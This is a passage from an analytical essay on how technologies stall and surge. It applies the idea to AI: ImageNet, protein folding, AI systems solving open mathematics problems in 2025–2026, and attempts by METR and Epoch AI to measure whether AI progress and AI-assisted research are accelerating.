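Language models have shown this on a small scale. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which two models with 137 and 175 billion parameters performed close to chance while a version of PaLM with 62 billion did better. The larger models were big enough but probably lacked better training data or some detail of design, though nobody has tested each difference separately. Similarly, researchers first found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more. Others soon got it to work at 11 billion, and an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion then beat much larger ones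 in human ratings. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes recent work in which further training after the main run often brings out a model's latent abilities.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, applied the same reasoning to AI as a whole, using the human brain as proof that a certain set of inputs is enough to produce human abilities. Erdil estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. In March 2025 AI developers already had that much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

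Erdil then estimated the chance that developers would find the missing algorithm by 2030. Evolution found such an algorithm, and physics limits the computation it could have used to about 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers had so far used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰, which leaves a gap of 15 to 19 factors of ten. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of them, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three and gives a chance of about 20%. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that all factors of ten are equally likely, and Erdil thought the true chance was higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

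Known methods can also pile up unused. Strassen's 1987 object had been in print for 39 years before Doğan and colleagues combined it with their new inequality to beat the pre-October record for matrix multiplication. Such combinations are possible only once all their parts exist, and some of the parts are themselves combinations. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which logic gates, the building blocks of computer chips, evolve towards set goals. Complex designs appeared only after designs of intermediate complexity. Progress on the final goal would look flat while the simulation was evolving the intermediate designs.

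Overhangs are obvious in hindsight, but they are also easy to imagine beforehand. A large stock of unused inputs leads to a surge only if a single piece is missing. If three are missing, adding the first may have no effect.

### New uses and late reorganisation

A technology can also surge without a breakthrough in the technology itself. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) calls the critical event speciation, a term he borrows from evolutionary biology to mean applying an existing technology to a new use. The new use rewards different qualities and may have far more money behind it, so the technology develops quickly in a new direction. The resulting form can then spread to other uses and push out older technologies, including some it could not compete with before.

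Levinthal's example is wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's experiments to the modern wireless telephone. A physicist showing that radio waves exist needs a signal that crosses a room, a ship's captain needs one that crosses a sea, and a telephone caller needs one that carries a voice. Because these uses have different goals, a metric for the old use is a poor guide to how quickly the technology will improve in the next.

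Most attempts at a new use probably fail. Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically failed at high rates, which makes it hard to pick out the new use that will matter. The few successes are also the ones historians write about.

A technology can be in use for decades before the gains arrive, because people have to reorganise their work around it. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, drew this lesson from electric power. In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that computers, lasers and fibre optics were spreading while measured productivity grew slowly. David found a similar puzzle around 1900. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to provide half.

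Many factories first adopted electricity by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, keeping the long shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines and buildings to suit the flow of work. American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened. Output per worker and machine had been on a plateau before the surge, while motors and generators had been improving all along.

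David (1989), in a longer version of the argument, warned that the comparison between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken literally. The comparison shows that a surge can follow a slow start, but not that every disappointing technology is about to surge, since some just don't help much.

### Technologies that speed up their own progress

If a technology helps people improve it, each gain speeds up work on the next. Whether this produces a surge depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. Suppose that every time a technology doubles in performance, research on it becomes 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. If the first takes five years, the next ones take 4, 3.2 and about 2.6 years. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 25 years, so some other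 limit must end the pattern first. If the next doubling instead takes 1.8 times as much work, each one takes 1.2 times as long as the last, and progress slows despite the feedback.

A technology can help improve itself without progress speeding up. Engineers have used computers to design new chips for decades, yet the cost of transistors has fallen at a fairly steady percentage rate. Either the help was modest or the problems got harder about as fast as the tools got better. AI is now the main candidate for a stronger effect, because AI systems do part of the work of AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters who study AI's inputs closely expect the current pace to last a few more years, and are unsure whether self-improvement will raise it after that.

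Other inputs can limit feedback, just as a slow part limits a design. If a technology does 90% of the research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace, research becomes only ten times as fast. The remaining work might be running laboratory experiments that take a fixed time or building factories. An early acceleration can therefore flatten out well before the simple calculation suggests.

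### Which surges give warning?

Thresholds give the best-tested warning of a surge, provided that someone measures the right thing. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that emergent abilities are hard to predict because small models all seem to perform the same. Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning weak models, which means training them further on one particular task. Fine-tuned models start to improve on a task at a lower level of general ability than ordinary models do, and that level falls along a regular curve as they get more examples. Extending the curve back to just a few examples forecasts when ordinary models will start to improve.

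They tried this on four tests that larger models had already begun to pass, and it accurately located the starting point on all four. In some cases the forecast used only models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach that point. If training computation quadrupled every year, that would give about a year's warning. But a forecaster has to know which task to test and have examples of it, which is difficult for an ability nobody has thought of yet.

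Researchers can sometimes forecast an internal change as well. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a model forms the components that let it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The formula is based on how much text the model processes at a time. Under it, doubling the length of each passage cuts the number of training steps needed by about a third. Chance still limits such forecasts, since Zhao and colleagues found that otherwise identical models with different random starting points can succeed or fail near a threshold.

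The other mechanisms vary in how much they reveal beforehand.

| Mechanism | What a forecaster can see beforehand | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The newcomer's own rate of progress, if it is public | A method that arrives already ahead |
| Bottleneck | Which part dominates the cost or the errors | When someone will improve it |
| Threshold | Success per step, loss, results after fine-tuning | Tasks that nobody thought to test |
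| Overhang | The size of the unused stock | When the missing piece will arrive, and whether it is the only one |
| New use | Perhaps a small group of users who already pay for it | Which use will take off |
| Reorganisation | How many users have redesigned their work | How large the gain will be |
| Feedback | Doubling times that keep getting shorter | When another input will hold it back |

Reorganisation probably gives the longest warning of a surge, because rebuilding factories takes years and anyone can watch it happen. Feedback can give very little warning, because it shows up as shorter doubling times, which also leave less time to react. For bottlenecks and overhangs, a forecaster may know roughly where a surge would come from or how large it could be, but has little basis for predicting the year.

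The October 2026 surge in matrix multiplication combined replacement with an overhang, and there was almost no public sign of it beforehand. Every specialist had access to Strassen's 1987 object, but no one could tell it was valuable without the inequality that came with the new proof.

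## What plateaus and surges has AI had?

A single AI model broke the matrix multiplication record and solved hundreds of other mathematical problems on the same day. AI had surged before, in image recognition and in biology. Those cases are easier to judge because people know what came next.

### Image recognition and protein folding

Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, date from the 1950s. By 1989 researchers at Bell Labs had trained one to read handwritten postcode digits, but in the 2000s most specialists in computer vision preferred other methods. In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per picture. The winners missed 28.2% of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that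 missed 15.3%. The runner-up, which used older methods, missed 26.2%.

The famous 2012 drop in error on the ImageNet contest was small when measured in years of progress. The error had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, so the 10.5-point drop equaled about 4.4 years of progress, or 3.4 more than the one year that had passed. That baseline has only two data points, though, and the more important effect was that the error began to fall faster. The winners cut it by about 9% between 2010 and 2011, and by about 38% a year between 2012 and 2015, when it reached 3.6%. A person who tried the same test missed about 5%, and the contest ended in 2017 with little left to measure.

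Neural networks had been on a plateau, although the contest scores had not. The network's basic design was more than 20 years old, but it had lacked a large set of labelled pictures, which ImageNet supplied, and cheap chips fast enough to train it on them. The method was an overhang, in that its potential existed before the data and computing power needed to use it.

In protein structure prediction, the metric itself plateaued. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and since 1994 teams in a contest called CASP have predicted shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the chain a prediction puts close to its true position. On the hardest proteins, those that resemble no known structure, the best team's median score stayed between roughly 30 and 40 from 2006 to 2016. Google DeepMind's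 AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned AlphaFold reached 87 in 2020. Scores also vary because the proteins change from one contest to the next, but by far less than 50 points. Forecasters had a warning in this case, because the first half of the surge came two years before the second.

### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large language model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text.

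These reports were probably right about pre-training, but the method that succeeded it was already in use. In September 2024 OpenAI had released an early version of o1, a reasoning model. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a correct answer, and the models work through a problem at length before replying. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems and o1 solved 83%. In December OpenAI announced that o1's successor, o3, had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. The research group that built the test later measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released, still a large jump.

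### Mathematics: from contests to open problems

High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, The Sociable reports, the equivalent of full marks on five of the six problems. That was enough for a gold medal, a level Google DeepMind's system also reached. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a core team of three people who spent two months on the final sprint. They used reinforcement learning methods meant for general reasoning, not tools built for mathematics.

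Olympiad problems have known answers, so the next test was problems that nobody had solved. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found existing papers that he had missed, as SoylentNews recounts.

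According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the first AI solution to an Erdős problem that held up came on 4 January 2026. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a problem about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier proof. They had noticed that the model made little progress when told that the answer was unknown, so their prompts made problems sound easier than they were.

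More controlled tests also showed rapid improvement. Early in 2026 a project called First Proof gave AI systems ten problems that its organisers had solved but not published. The systems confidently offered proofs of all ten, and two passed expert review. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reports a June round with ten different problems. Referees gave a passing grade to at least one of the four systems on seven of them. Both the problems and the systems changed between rounds, so the rise from two to seven is only a rough measure of improvement.

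On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. He thought that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface grows only barely faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to build arrangements with more pairs than that. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Quanta Magazine and The Decoder report that within about a week, human mathematicians had adapted the technique to disprove a version of another major conjecture.

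Results then came faster. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when certain maps made from polynomials can be reversed. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten results from a version of the company's next model, Astra. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found its scholarship poor, Scientific American reports. Finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 in computing, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

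### How many problems did AI fail to solve?

A list of successes can't show how good a system is without the number of attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI knew that number for the August results, and Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. The mathematician Terence Tao had raised the same objection to AI's successes in general, and had also objected that costs were undisclosed and human help was unclear.

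Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a test to meet these objections. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 open problems on his site. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no internet access and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

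Extra attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five. The full pattern of repeats is more informative than the score:

- Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four.
- It resolved one in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three.
- On 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures it made 172 further attempts and resolved none.

A few problems were well within the model's ability, a few were at its limit, and most were beyond it at any budget the team tried. The score may understate the model's mathematical ability, because a correct argument can be too laborious to write in Lean, especially if it relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks.

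With the October release, OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 open problems to the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes result. The 722 manuscripts covered 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 (about 234 problems) as fully solved. In another 27%, the model had settled special cases.

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
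|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 68 selected Erdős conjectures, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| The same conjectures, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| October release, full or partial | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Google DeepMind's 353 were formal statements of Erdős problems, some of them parts or variants of the same problem, and its nine successes unambiguously solved only four problems. OpenAI has not published the list of problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't judge how hard the 4,000 were. Still, every share in the table is below 10%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a much higher rate, 45%.

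### The October release and the Riemann hypothesis

The October results covered most areas of mathematics, and 90 of them were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for odd cases that break a rule. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI prompted the model to resolve the problem fully even if it was "open", much as Barreto and Price had learned to do. Andrew Sutherland of MIT argued that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model. The proofs could still be correct if that claim were false.

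The average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $0.4 million and $4 million.

Computer checking covered part of the release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported 127 problems with Lean code. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues put the number with a complete Lean proof at about 156, or 42%. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

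The most striking result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any band of fixed width within that strip. The October proof rules out zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, ignoring slower-growing factors, compared with about 10⁸ if the full hypothesis holds.

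A proof of the full hypothesis followed within seven weeks. Alpöge, who had found it with Claude, posted it on 20 November. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler case he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps that he could not yet fully explain. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Others soon compressed the code to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000.

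The objection about missing denominators mostly doesn't apply to this result, because people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem whose solution would be a sign of very capable AI. The earlier successes could have been famous problems that happened to suit AI.

By early December there was enough data to compare the surge with past progress. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which matches the October release.

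This count can help only for a short time in telling whether mathematics has had a one-time jump in level or a change in rate. Only 68 of the 100 problems remain, and at the recent pace they would all be solved in little more than a year. If solving slows before then, it may be because the easier problems were solved first.

Longer lists of solved problems have the opposite weakness, because their totals mostly measure how many agents people are running. Left to Solve, a website launched on 26 November, lets anyone put an AI agent to work on tens of thousands of open problems. Four days later it reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that many came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some agents had proved a statement that had been mistranslated into Lean.

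### Where discovery sped up and where it didn't

METR's survey *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from August 2026, before the October release, compared mathematics with two other kinds of discovery. The sharpest acceleration was in finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can use. The following increases assume that each 2026 count continues at the same pace to the end of the year.

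| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Pace against 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The last column probably understates AI's part, since people who use AI need not mention it, but it doesn't show by how much. In the first half of 2026, disclosed flaws were up 45% on the previous six months, while flaws that attackers are known to have exploited were up only 10%.

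METR saw a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had helped to solve three problems from famous lists in 2026. Previously, just under two problems a year were solved from one such list, compiled by the mathematician Ben Green.

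METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms. It examined seven records, including the matrix multiplication exponent. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 without speeding up, and the record for compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia had not moved since October 2023. AI had set the newest acknowledged record for training a small image classifier quickly, cutting the time by about 23%, but earlier improvements had been as large.

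METR offered four candidate explanations for the differences:

1. People may simply have spent more on using AI to find software flaws.
2. Some fields may be harder for language models, because of how developers train them or because of the nature of the problems.
3. Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially those that make their own AI cheaper to run.
4. Some fields may have better records, so that an acceleration shows up sooner.

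Events since August favour the third more strongly than the evidence METR had. OpenAI's internal model had solved hundreds of problems before the public saw any of the proofs, including the one that broke the matrix multiplication plateau. Companies had also reported private gains in efficiency. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one key operation in its Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%, and OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with improving the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

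### Why did mathematics surge?

Several of the mechanisms that can end a plateau seem to have worked together. The clearest is a stock of known methods that had not yet been applied to the problems they could solve. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick, and two papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The unit distance disproof also applied tools from one branch of mathematics to another, and Leech and colleagues describe the October zeta result as largely a way of making two existing methods compatible. The literature used to train a model covers nearly every branch of mathematics, while a person can master only a few.

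It is still unclear how much of the surge comes from recombining known techniques. Bloom judges that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to familiar techniques, but he counts the unit distance result and two others as a watershed. Sauer called the solutions that used the trick "deeply creative". Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small change that everyone had missed, so a problem's fame is a poor guide to how new its solution is.

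A threshold effect also fits this pattern, because a proof fails if any one step fails. With 200 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time produces a correct proof 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds 82% of the time. Checking solutions for mistakes raises reliability. Price did this by feeding each solution into a fresh chatbot and asking it to look for mistakes, and the companies have automated similar loops.

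Effort made a difference too. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the most famous problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The results also began to build on one another. The October proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release.

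Easy verification alone can't explain why optimisation lagged, because a faster algorithm is as easy to check as a proof. The number of targets is a likelier explanation. A model that solves 6% of 4,000 problems produces about 240 solutions, and the field appears to be in upheaval. The same success rate on the seven records that METR tracked would give an expected 0.4 breakthroughs, so an observer would most likely see none. Software flaws, like open problems, are numerous, and a tester can confirm each one separately. Most optimisation records, by contrast, are single numbers that specialists have already worked on for years.

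AI faces a further limit in fields that depend on experiment. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that theoretical computer science fell to AI soon after mathematics because it too is purely deductive, whereas physicists need experiments to choose between equally consistent theories. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. AlphaFold is a partial exception. It succeeded in biology, an experimental science, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century measuring.

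## Is AI progress speeding up now, and can the measures tell?

Mathematics is only one field, and it suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Forecasters need a metric that covers many kinds of work to tell whether AI progress in general is speeding up. The two best-known metrics of this kind are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI.

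### How the two yardsticks work

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists, mostly in software, to do each task and averages their successful times to estimate its length. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It also found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

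A model with a two-hour time horizon can't do every two-hour job. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also times people who are new to each problem, so an employee who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

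The ECI combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together, because a plain average wouldn't work when models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on a comparable scale. A model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

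The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) behaves like a logarithmic scale because equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by equal factors. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, offers a rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in the ECI. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

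### The rate change of 2024

That is much faster than the original seven months. To find out when the pace changed, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each of four metrics and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. In 2024, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then began improving two to three times as fast as the others.

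Epoch AI could not determine the new rate precisely, because several steadily accelerating curves fitted the data almost as well as a change in rate did. It also could not isolate the cause, because within a few months companies had begun spending more computing power on each answer, using more reinforcement learning and training models to reason at length.

The fourth metric, built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training for those conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

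The three metrics that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks. A computer can mark the answers, so these tasks are easy to test and to train on with reinforcement learning. An index of checkable tasks therefore gives more weight to the skills that companies can train most directly, and progress on other work may be slower.

### Mythos: a jump or a new rate?

In spring 2026 forecasters had to judge a possible acceleration while it was happening. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. According to Anthropic's technical report on a later model, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. AI Impacts counts progress as a jump only if it is at least ten years ahead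 of trend, so this would not qualify. By Naam's rule of thumb, though, a gain of that size more than doubles the length of task a model can handle.

It was unclear whether the jump meant faster progress. Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend line, which is consistent with Mythos being a one-off. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score didn't show how fast the best models were improving. The writer Benjamin Todd reported that outsiders thought Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's index it looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader objected that both estimates came from the same Anthropic data.

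Revenue was no clearer a sign of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

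Some of this uncertainty was unavoidable. If Mythos was a one-time jump, later models should have stayed about 5.8 points above the old trend line, whereas if the rate of progress had doubled, they should have pulled further away by 13.6 points a year. After three months, the two cases would differ by only 3.4 points. Epoch AI's interval for a single model can be wider than that. For example, it scores the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. If Anthropic's index is about as noisy, one new model after three months could not have distinguished the two cases, and even six months would have been barely enough.

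The time horizon could not settle the question either, because METR's tasks were saturated, meaning too easy to show further improvement. METR can locate the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of the longer tasks, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest ones. Understanding AI wrote that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or "just a statistical artifact". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

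Even before saturation, the error was about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for Opus 4.5, according to Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), so a measured eight hours could be anywhere from four to sixteen. That range spans two doublings, or more than eight months of progress at the recent pace, compared with about five months for the Mythos jump.

The evidence for a rate change came from models the public could not use. Anthropic finished training three more of these between July and October, which The Indian Express lists by the names METR used, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The results for Model 2, the earliest of the three, were mixed. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5.

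With all three models included, the points no longer fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, as thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) In the autumn, an outsider with only public scores could still have defended the single-jump reading.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

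Outsiders learned about the later models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff had worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of gains in efficiency, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests.

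METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Based on all the evidence, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. A separate estimate, based on the AECI alone, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Anthropic's own estimate, in its report on the model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

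METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It roughly estimates that 80% of the present speed-up comes from using AI in research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI use would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would be about 1.2. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the research, mostly using AI as an assistant.

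Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't flatly contradict METR, which ruled out only one input, the computing power used for training. Some AI use is also a form of spending, because agents cost money to run.

Measuring AI's contribution through the people who use it has proved difficult. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the company's. METR had earlier run a more rigorous trial comparing how long software developers took with and without AI. METR (2026) reports that by February 2026 many developers were refusing to take part because they did not want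 to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part.

The weakest part of the twofold estimate may be its baseline. METR lists three reasons why the estimate may be too high: causes other than AI, the AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to check, and the possibility that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, was unusually slow. Naam similarly argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The baseline also mixes models from before and after the arrival of reasoning, and Epoch AI found very different rates of progress in those two periods. If a more representative baseline were 25% higher, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

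METR gives three reasons its estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, more automation of research could speed up progress further, and gains on the AECI had sometimes understated real-world gains. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

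Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended on hidden evidence. Much of that evidence allowed several interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about it, though most of those on the project settled on roughly a doubling. Chan and Huamani report in the same article that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

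### Do the tests overstate real work?

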